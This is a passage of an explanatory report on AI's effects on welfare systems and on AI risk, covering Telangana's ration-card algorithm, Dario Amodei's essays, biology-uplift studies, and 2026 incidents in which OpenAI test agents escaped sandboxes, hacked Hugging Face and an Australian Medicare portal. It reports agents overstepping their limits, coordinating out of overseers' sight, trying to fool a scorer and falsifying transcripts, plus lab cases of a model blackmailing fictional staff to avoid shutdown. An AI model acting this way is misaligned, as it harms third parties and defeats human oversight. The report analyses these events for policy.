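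Telangana had previously said that the system linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases, and that it had corrected most of those errors. Even a low error rate can make many of the accusations false. Suppose 50 of 1,000 families with ration cards own a car. The software flags all 50, but also wrongly links a car to 2% of the other 950, which is 19 families. More than a quarter of the 69 families it flags do not own a car.

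David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty International, told the journalists that governments have a reason to tolerate such mistakes because they pay for these systems to catch fraud and have to show that the systems are worth the money, which encourages them to flag more people. Posidex advertises savings of several billion rupees a year for a state government.

Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in Telangana's IT department, dismissed the concerns as "misgivings". He said the old system of visits relied on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that several departments had checked samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". Indian governments had indeed often found officials diverting subsidies to people who weren't entitled to them. But the state refused to release the software's code or the format of its data, saying that the company had rights over them. Amnesty International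 spent a year trying to audit the system but couldn't get access. Its report therefore explains how such software works and why it worries the organisation, but doesn't measure how often Samagra Vedika is wrong.

Other states have built similar systems. The Pulitzer Center series found that an algorithm in Haryana had recorded thousands of living people as dead, and the government stopped their pensions until they could prove they were alive.

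### What separates help from harm

Togo used its model to distribute new cash aid, while Telangana used its software to refuse or withdraw food rations. Wrongly denying or withdrawing aid leaves a poor family without help. But a family that loses its rations has usually planned around them, and an official had already judged that it needed them. Withdrawing aid from a better-off household, as in the example of 300 places, helps the poor only if a poorer household receives it instead. Otherwise it only saves money. Telangana's government at first presented the cancellations as large savings.

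Removing people from an aid list can still be justified. If half the places go to people who aren't poor, leaving the list alone is unfair to everyone who is waiting. But a government needs stronger evidence about each person to remove them than to give them emergency cash.

It also matters whether people can challenge a decision. That is easier with Samagra Vedika than with the phone models, because people can show that they don't own a car more easily than they can show that a thousand statistics about their phone calls make them look richer than they are. This difficulty is tolerable for a few months of emergency payments, but much less so for a permanent register. The right to appeal also does little good if officials can ignore it. Bee proved that the car wasn't hers and still didn't get her card. Reuters Institute's *How journalists can hold algorithms accountable in India* observes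 that digital systems are supposed to remove middlemen but tend to replace them with new ones, such as enrolment agents and help-desk staff.

In Telangana, the burden of proof fell on the people least able to meet it. Officials had to give reasons and evidence only when they disagreed with the software's result. The state held the vehicle records and could have checked who owned the car far more easily than a widow could. It could have taken on the burden itself by continuing each family's rations until an official had visited. Instead, the Supreme Court had to order visits six years after the system was introduced. The World Bank recommends that governments use existing laws first, but in this case that remedy took a long time.

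Strong institutions don't prevent these failures, though they may expose them sooner. The World Bank notes that between 2015 and 2019, an automated system at the Dutch tax authority wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, a disproportionate number of them from migrant backgrounds. Some lost their jobs or went bankrupt. After a parliamentary inquiry, the prime minister and his cabinet resigned in 2021.

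The last difference is whether anyone counts the errors. The researchers in Togo and Bangladesh did, which is why critics can cite exact error rates. Telangana's departments say they checked samples, but the state has published no data that would let outsiders verify this. Checking would have been cheap. If officials had visited 1,000 randomly chosen families before cancelling their cards and found 7.5% of them eligible, they would have known the true share to within about two percentage points. At $4 each, the typical cost of an asset survey, the visits would have cost about $4,000.

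## The warnings: AI as the greatest danger of the century

The danger framing is about harms that could reach millions of people at once, whereas the harms described so far mostly reached one family at a time, through a cancelled ration card or bad medical advice. One of its best-known advocates is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which builds the Claude models. He also holds the development framing, and has written one of the most hopeful accounts of what AI could do for poor countries. He stands to make a great deal of money from AI, which is a good reason to check his claims against other people's evidence.

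### The hopeful essay

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei describes what might follow from "powerful AI", a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and guesses that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. The World Bank's "century in a decade" is a similar phrase, but the bank is mostly discussing tools that already exist, while Amodei's five to ten years begin only when powerful AI arrives.

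For poor countries, Amodei was most confident about health. He thought that about half of AI's health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. Campaigns have wiped out diseases such as smallpox, and some new methods would make such campaigns easier. For example, a single-dose malaria vaccine would spare health workers from treating the same people repeatedly.

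His economic vision was much bolder. In what he called a "dream scenario", developing economies would grow by 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI's help and half from the spread of new technology. He wrote that this would lift sub-Saharan Africa from about $2,000 per person to China's level in five to ten years. At 20% a year, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is about $13,000, so even ten years would be slightly too short, and population growth would lengthen the time needed. The World Bank's most optimistic case for developing economies is growth of 4.9% a year.

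Amodei stressed that the dream scenario wouldn't happen by default. He was less sure that AI could fix economies than that it could invent medicines, because of corruption and weak institutions. The Kenyan clinics and the Telangana ration cards suggest he was right to worry about institutions.

The essay also proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI and then share the benefits with countries that support the coalition. Amodei compares this offer to Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". The comparison is loose, because the nuclear treaty required most members to renounce a weapon, while Amodei would ask countries to back one side's political strategy. A non-aligned government might find that harder to accept.

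### The line about a century

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei asks readers to imagine that 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027 and can take ten actions for every one of ours. In the essay's most quoted line, he writes that a competent security official would probably tell a head of state that this was "the single most serious national security threat we've faced in a century, possibly ever".

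The judgement therefore depends on AI reaching that level. Fortune (2026) kept the condition, reporting that powerful AI "may pose" such a threat, and noted that Amodei hadn't said which threat of a century ago he had in mind. Slogans about the greatest danger of the century usually omit the condition. Amodei also wrote that he didn't mean to convey certainty "or even likelihood", and that humanity's odds are good if it acts carefully.

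He listed five dangers:

- AI systems could develop harmful goals and overpower people.
- Terrorists or lone attackers could use AI to cause mass destruction.
- A government or company could use it to seize power.
- AI could cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
- Rapid change could destabilise societies in ways nobody predicted.

He worries more about seizures of power than about terrorism, and puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of possible culprits, with AI companies such as his own further down. He also admits that protecting against one danger can worsen another. For example, monitoring everyone to stop bioterrorists gives a government the tools of a police state.

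### From "untenable" to "slow the pace"

In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company stopped, others would continue, and if all the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. He wanted the United States to deny China advanced chips. This would give democracies a lead of a few years, which they could use to build AI more carefully.

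In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was that in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

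His plan has three parts:

1. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with the access of an employee, much as supervisors sit inside some banks. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

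Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI might go wrong. He now thinks an extra year or two would be useful, because researchers can learn from current models both what goes wrong and how to fix it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed laws requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement. The change is smaller than it first appears. By "pacing" he means giving companies time to make each model safe. He doesn't propose a halt to training, and he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

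The New Indian Express opinion piece *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that the plan has two weaknesses. The plan would have the United States slow down and widen its lead over China at the same time, which gives China little reason to join. It is also hard to verify from outside. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty covered atmospheric tests, which other countries could detect, but left out underground tests, which they couldn't. A data centre training a more advanced model looks much like one answering users' questions. Embedded evaluators would solve this only for companies that let them in.

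### Four claims that evidence can test

Amodei's case for danger, like most others, rests on four claims:

1. AI systems keep getting more capable.
2. Capable systems help people do serious harm, or act against their operators' intentions.
3. Safeguards don't keep up.
4. Some of the resulting harm can't be undone.

The broadest review of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed it. It came out in February, so it doesn't cover that summer's events.

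The evidence for rising capability is strong. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. Amodei cites about four hours, a figure from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, but it is for tasks the model completes only half the time. Bengio and colleagues also call performance "jagged", because models that solve Olympiad mathematics problems still fail at some simple tasks. Amodei concedes that progress may not continue.

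Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks, and Amodei says that AI has led large-scale attacks for state espionage. He worries less about cyberattacks than about biological weapons, because cyberattacks are less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up. The evidence on biological weapons comes from tests instead of attacks. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

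Most of the evidence on loss of control available in February came from laboratories. In one experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees to avoid being shut down, and Amodei says leading models from other companies often did the same. Critics object that experimenters set up these situations to produce bad behaviour. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. In one test, Anthropic told a model not to cheat in the company's real training environments but left it opportunities to do so. The model cheated, then began behaving destructively in unrelated ways. The wider bad behaviour stopped when researchers told the model that cheating was allowed, which suggests that such problems can be fixed once found. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of the time weren't capable enough to cause a loss of control but were improving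 in relevant ways.

The evidence on whether safeguards are keeping up is mixed. Anthropic runs extra software that detects and blocks answers about biological weapons, which accounts for nearly 5% of the cost of running some models, and Amodei says it holds up well against determined attempts to get round it. But no law requires companies to do this, and competitors can save money by not doing it. Safety tests are also becoming less reliable because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model internally so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse. Basic protections outside AI are missing too. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order supplied a sequence from the 1918 flu virus.

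The claim about irreversible harm rests mainly on reasoning. A contagious disease spreads by itself, while vaccines and treatments have to be organised, so much of the damage may happen before a response begins. Amodei's most extreme example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Natural enzymes might be unable to break these organisms down, so they could spread unchecked. A 2024 report by scientists estimated that mirror bacteria could plausibly be created in "one to few decades". Amodei says an AI system would have to be far more powerful than today's to speed this up.

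A person can accept most of this argument and still think a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose someone gives continued progress an 80% chance, serious misuse or loss of control a 50% chance if progress continues, safeguards a 50% chance of failing to stop it, and the result a 20% chance of being irreversible. Multiplying these made-up numbers gives 4%. Few governments would accept even that chance of an irreversible disaster if they could reduce it cheaply, so much of the disagreement about policy is about how much the precautions would cost.

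### Can AI help a novice in a laboratory?

The claim about biological weapons has had one direct test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work either with language models and the internet or with the internet alone. The participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic material. The study mainly measured how many completed the core sequence of tasks.

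Only 4 of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The result is evidence against the fear that a chatbot can turn anyone into a virologist. Laboratory work involves more than reading instructions, and a beginner can still contaminate a sample or misjudge when cells are ready.

Nine successes are too few to rule out a sizeable effect, however. By a standard calculation, these counts are compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a fifth to nearly three times as likely to succeed as those without AI. The AI group also did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

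That range includes no benefit at all, but it also overlaps with Amodei's estimate. He wrote that by mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. He was probably referring in part to a trial that Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those with the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. A good plan is easier to produce than a working virus, which may explain why Anthropic found a larger benefit.

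A multiplier also means little without the baseline risk, since tripling a one-in-a-million chance still leaves it tiny. Amodei replies that a great many people will have access to these systems, and that a mass killing "only has to materialize once". But he concedes that most disturbed people may lack the patience for months of laboratory work, and calls this the best objection to his view.

Newer models are stronger than those in the trial, and no one seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Developers' assessments have become more worrying, though developers distinguish between kinds of users. In its June 2026 system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also judged that the model hadn't crossed its threshold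 for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, because a well-funded team already has the hands-on skills that the novices lacked.

Outsiders can't easily check such statements. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission that Anthropic chooses "what to include and omit" in its safety reports, which Amodei himself uses to argue for embedded evaluators.

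### What the signatories asked for

Many people besides Amodei have warned about AI, and their demands have become more specific over time. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the researchers behind modern AI, and the heads of three leading companies: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement proposed no law or limit, so people who disagreed about what to do could all sign it.

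The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, went much further, calling for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that such systems could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building them. Hinton and Bengio signed again, as did Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign.

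By July 2026, when the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, the argument had turned to the speed of AI development. Amodei's September essay uses the same phrase and links to the letter's website. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk of xAI backed Amodei's essay. But Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk replied only "Dario is right" and that Altman promised only to adopt embedded evaluators.

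Signatures are evidence of what well-informed people fear, and it matters that Hinton and Bengio signed. The signatures are weak evidence of how likely extinction is, because someone who thinks the chance is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% can sign the same sentence. They also don't show how many experts declined to sign.

### If AI is an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but expect its effects to unfold over decades rather than suddenly. They distinguish between improving AI models, building useful products from them, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last of these is slow, especially in hospitals and other places where mistakes are dangerous, so a sudden jump in what models can do needn't produce a sudden change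 in the world.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model's developer is best placed to stop misuse. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it came from a salesperson or a fraudster, but an email provider can see that the same message went to a million people. They would put more effort into defences such as email filters, software fixes and checks on DNA orders. They oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, partly because everyone would then depend on those companies' security.

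The evidence on benefits mostly supports them. AI Consult did little in Nairobi until Penda coached its staff, and chatbots reached many countries long before anyone could show that they made patients healthier. The biology trial also fits their view, since the difficulty of practical work limited how much better advice helped.

The weakness of their argument is that harm may not require institutions to change. A health ministry has to train thousands of people before a tool improves care, but a criminal needs only one working attack and has no regulator to satisfy. Loss of control could happen before any customer uses a model, as it did in July when OpenAI was still testing its agents. If AI helps build its successors, slow adoption by hospitals and farms would do little to slow that process, because the AI companies themselves are the ones adopting it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026)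 reported in January that AI was doing 90% of the programming behind Anthropic's products.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that attackers face obstacles too, and that defenders have the same tools and usually more money. That is plausible for banks and large software companies, but less reassuring for the old computer systems in poorer countries that the World Bank worries about. Slow adoption could therefore delay the benefits of AI in those countries more than it delays the dangers.

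### Warnings as self-promotion

A company that warns its product could overthrow governments is also advertising how powerful the product is. Quartz observed that Amodei's January essay "reads as a positioning statement", and Gizmodo noted that Anthropic is building the country of geniuses he warns about. Anthropic has confidentially filed draft documents for a public share sale, and The New Indian Express reports an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion, so Amodei has an interest in investors believing that AI will be extraordinarily powerful. In reply to people who had advised him to keep quiet, he has also noted that Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold during a year in which it publicly disagreed with the American government about regulation. That growth also shows that warning about AI hasn't hurt Anthropic's business.

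Critics also suspect that leading companies want rules that keep out competitors. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to get the regulation they want. Some of Amodei's proposals would help Anthropic by holding back Chinese competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he supports limits on chip sales to China and measures against unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains its model on a better model's answers.

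His other proposals fit the theory less well. Anthropic supported Californian and New York laws that apply to the largest developers and exempt smaller companies, whereas a company that feared start-ups would want the laws to cover them. Embedded evaluators would also expose Anthropic's own mistakes. Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, though they could still enjoy influence and success.

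Some of the harshest criticism of Anthropic comes from people who think AI is more dangerous than Amodei does. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the company's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and says that it encourages rivals to race by racing itself. Amodei answers that good practices spread when a leading company adopts them, because others have to compete for the same employees and customers. That may be true of publishing safety reports, which costs little, but it is less likely to be true of delaying a profitable model.

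None of this shows whether the warnings are right. A motive to exaggerate is a good reason to give Anthropic's unpublished measurements less weight, but Bengio's findings and the biology trial don't depend on Amodei's honesty. Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks, the reverse of the incentive critics see in Amodei.

### Do warnings distract from present harms?

When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other AI ethics researchers objected that talk of distant disasters drew attention away from people AI was already harming. The World Bank makes a milder version of this argument, advising developing countries to leave worries about doom to the rich world. If this argument is right, each headline about extinction makes it harder for someone like Bismillah Bee, the widow who lost her ration card, to be heard.

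Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract ordinary readers from AI's present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, then asked them how worried they were about different risks.

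Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms. They remained more concerned about present harms than about distant ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments were large and the researchers registered their plans in advance, so this is good evidence against the simplest form of the objection. But reading a few headlines once is different from years of news coverage, and both countries are rich. The experiments also measured worry, which can grow more easily than a government's budget or the time ministers have.

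## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems

The break-in at Hugging Face that alarmed Amodei happened during an OpenAI test in July 2026. Another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government health website in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September. Nobody had told the agents to attack either organisation.

### The Hugging Face breach

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and use security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to test the models' full capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most advanced models, took part, but a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage.

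From 8 July, agents bypassed the controls and reached the internet. They found login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and exploited them along with flaws in the company's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers, obtained internal passwords and copied four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had announced a break-in. The next day it told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible.

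OpenAI had had plenty of warning:

- **8 May:** An agent got a task that depended on online files it couldn't open. OpenAI hadn't meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to break out of its sandbox and failed.
- **12–13 May:** Another agent left a note on a shared internal service asking for a missing file. Other agents found the notes and added their own, creating a message board.
- **26 May:** By this date, agents had used a security flaw to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at around the same time.
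- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** The agents' activity had crashed the shared service, and staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They closed the gaps they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July.

A day later, agents had a new message board. OpenAI says its incident response managers hadn't grasped the importance of the first one, and concedes that some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

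### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR and one, the chief scientist, from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six unpaid days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts, which record what an agent wrote and did.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share found the board. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on it at the height of the attack quickly took part.

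Many of the agents on the board had received impossible tasks by mistake. Within hours they worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks. Their messages show that they wrongly expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of them looked for ways to fool the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators conclude that the agents apparently attacked it mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

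According to earlier accounts, the agents were looking for answers to the test. The investigators' explanation fits the facts better, because stolen answers would have been little use to agents that could already produce them. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, likewise said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

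The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined because it would help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. At least 20% of the agents studied showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful falsifications, all small. In every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to deceive the scorer rather than people.

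A model's written reasoning is only a partial guide to why it acts. The investigation was also narrow. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. OpenAI could remove confidential information, although the investigators say they flagged every removal that mattered to their conclusions. METR now wants independent investigations of root causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, these would examine which training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

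### The Medicare portal

The agent that got into the Australian website was researching medical spending, not taking a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that it first tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national statistics agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, it hacked into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. This, too, was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

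OpenAI later told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or passwords. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that the agent copied unpublished health statistics, but only totals, and that the government also believes no personal data leaked.

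News of the breach took three months to reach the prime minister's office:

| Event | Date | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 |
| Prime minister's office hears of it | 19 September | 9 |

For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach, which it found by reviewing billions of test and training runs. The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles even met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email. On 12 August, GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) covered the Australian AI Safety Institute's first publication, which was about the risks of AI agents interacting across organisations.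 The institute didn't hear about the Medicare breach for another five weeks.

The government was also slow. OpenAI wrote to a public tip-off address that staff checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone began to deal with the message. The flaw was not confirmed until 15 September.

### What Australia did

White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman didn't attend. Kwon said that OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, and that an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in an unexpected way. He said this let the company warn New South Wales within 48 hours about another intrusion, in which an agent got into a research database on crime statistics. That is much faster than 83 days,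 but an alarm that sounds once an agent is inside shortens the delay without preventing the intrusion.

By September, OpenAI's agents had got into at least four Australian government sites. Anthropic told the same hearing that, after the Hugging Face breach, it had searched hundreds of millions of its records and found no similar cases on Australian sites.

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. He told reporters that they included "mandatory AI company reporting", according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. However, the third recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". As of that day, no company had a new duty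 to report, and the government hasn't published the review's findings.

Albanese also announced an AI safety regulator. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, the government will consider obligations for AI companies, such as allowing independent tests of their models. It will also consider a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

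OpenAI will probably face no penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of Australian press coverage, claims that the agent broke no current law. But the federal police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime. Under the planned rules, companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. That is sensible, because OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and heavy fines for what such searches reveal would discourage companies from making them.

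In September, a minister said the government hoped to introduce legislation by the end of the year and pass it in early 2027. On 1 December, Information Age still described the law as planned for 2027.

### One measured rate

On 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that two outside testers had caught Anthropic's and OpenAI's most advanced models trying to compromise other organisations' systems, sometimes successfully. One of the testers, the government-run UK AI Security Institute, published enough detail to calculate how often this happened.

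UK AISI ran a single cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs (8.2%), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run.

The actions included sending malicious files to real people and planting hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools. In the case that worried the institute most, Mythos 5 tried to get a volunteer software maintainer to accept its code. Scientific American reports that the volunteer refused and that the institute found no evidence of harm to anyone. The institute still called the attempt the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, possibly deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

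The 8.2% doesn't describe ordinary use, such as a clerk asking an agent to summarise a file. The institute had set the agents a hacking task, deliberately given them live internet access, and switched off OpenAI's filters against misuse. OpenAI adds that nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do online, which the institute accepts as a possible contributing cause.

The average also hides a large difference between models. Scientific American reports that there were seven models. If each had run the challenge equally often, Mythos 5 would have misbehaved in about half of its runs, and five of the other six would never have misbehaved.

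A much lower rate could still matter at scale. If agents in ordinary use were a thousand times less likely to do something like this, a service that handled a million tasks a day would still produce about 80 incidents daily. Nobody has published the real rate for ordinary use, and the Medicare agent shows that an agent can end up hacking even when its task doesn't involve hacking.

### Loss of control or poor security?

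One of the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot" that might be the last. The agents' behaviour supports this reading. Over several days, hundreds of agents that were supposed to be isolated organised themselves without instructions. They recognised that the attack was out of bounds and went ahead anyway. When OpenAI closed one route, they found another almost at once.

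Computer security specialists can see familiar mistakes in the same events. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the cybersecurity research firm IANS, emphasises gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. OpenAI accidentally set impossible tasks, gave many agents the same login and let a test continue after an alarm. Hugging Face users had left passwords in public, and Services Australia had an old portal with a security flaw. By OpenAI's own assessment, the safeguards in its public products would have recognised the Hugging Face activity as unsafe.

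Poor security explains how the agents got out, but not why they kept trying. An ordinary program that can't find a file stops and reports an error. These agents treated the missing file as a problem to solve, and the restrictions on them as part of that problem. Developers want agents that don't give up easily, but OpenAI warned in its list of lessons that persistence can make this kind of misbehaviour worse. Better sandboxes would reduce the danger, but they wouldn't remove the agents' tendency to keep trying.

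The agents clearly acted against their operators' intentions, but loss of control also requires that people can't readily stop them, and that is less clear. OpenAI began to contain its agents within about a day of noticing them, and the British institute did so in about an hour. But nobody stopped the Hugging Face attack while it was happening. The investigators found that it faded mainly because many of the test runs had ended and the agents had learned nothing useful about the scorer. People could have switched the agents off at any time if they had known there was a reason to.

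The incidents support one of Amodei's assumptions, that large groups of agents can coordinate an attack nobody asked for. The incidents don't show how likely a catastrophe is. The agents were trying to pass a test or finish a research task. They copied code and statistics, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. Damage on the scale Amodei fears would take a much more capable system or a much worse goal, and his estimate of the damage a more capable swarm could do is still a forecast.

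The small scale of the harm isn't very reassuring either. The Medicare portal held totals, but if the same flaw had been in a database of patient records, the agent might have opened those instead.

### Health and welfare systems

Australia hadn't installed the agent that got into its portal. A government can therefore face this risk without buying any AI, so even a country that stays out of the AI race needs to fix its old websites. *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, from Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework, warns that frontier AI makes old systems and known flaws more dangerous.

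Governments that do install agents take on a further risk. AI Consult, the assistant in the Nairobi clinics, only gives advice, but an agent that processed benefit claims would need a login and permission to change records. Welfare offices also regularly face impossible tasks, such as a claim that depends on a lost birth certificate or on two databases that disagree about a name. An agent instructed to close the case might invent the missing detail or look for it in systems it isn't authorized to access. Agents on the market have safeguards that the ones in these incidents lacked, but a ministry would be relying on the supplier's assurance that they work.

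A ministry can limit the damage at low cost. It can give an agent a read-only copy of the data and have an official approve every change. It can keep patient records off any machine that serves a public website. It can also contractually require the supplier to report an intrusion within a fixed number of hours, to a phone line staffed day and night.

These steps still need staff, and even Services Australia struggled, despite having a round-the-clock security centre and specialists who test its systems for weaknesses. Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reports that auditors had already found Services Australia's arrangements for handling cyber incidents only "partly effective". Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke says AI has cut the time attackers take to exploit a flaw after its discovery from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. His figures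 may be rough, but an inbox that staff open once a day is too slow if attackers move at anything like that speed.

AI also helps defenders find flaws, which then have to be repaired. Someone used an OpenAI model to find a serious weakness in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, and in October governments and companies rushed to repair it. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este aici. Nu putem da timpul înapoi* reports that several governments temporarily closed their sites. Closing a site for a few days is a reasonable precaution, but in a country where only a handful of people can install the repair, the closure could last much longer and leave families unable to claim benefits.

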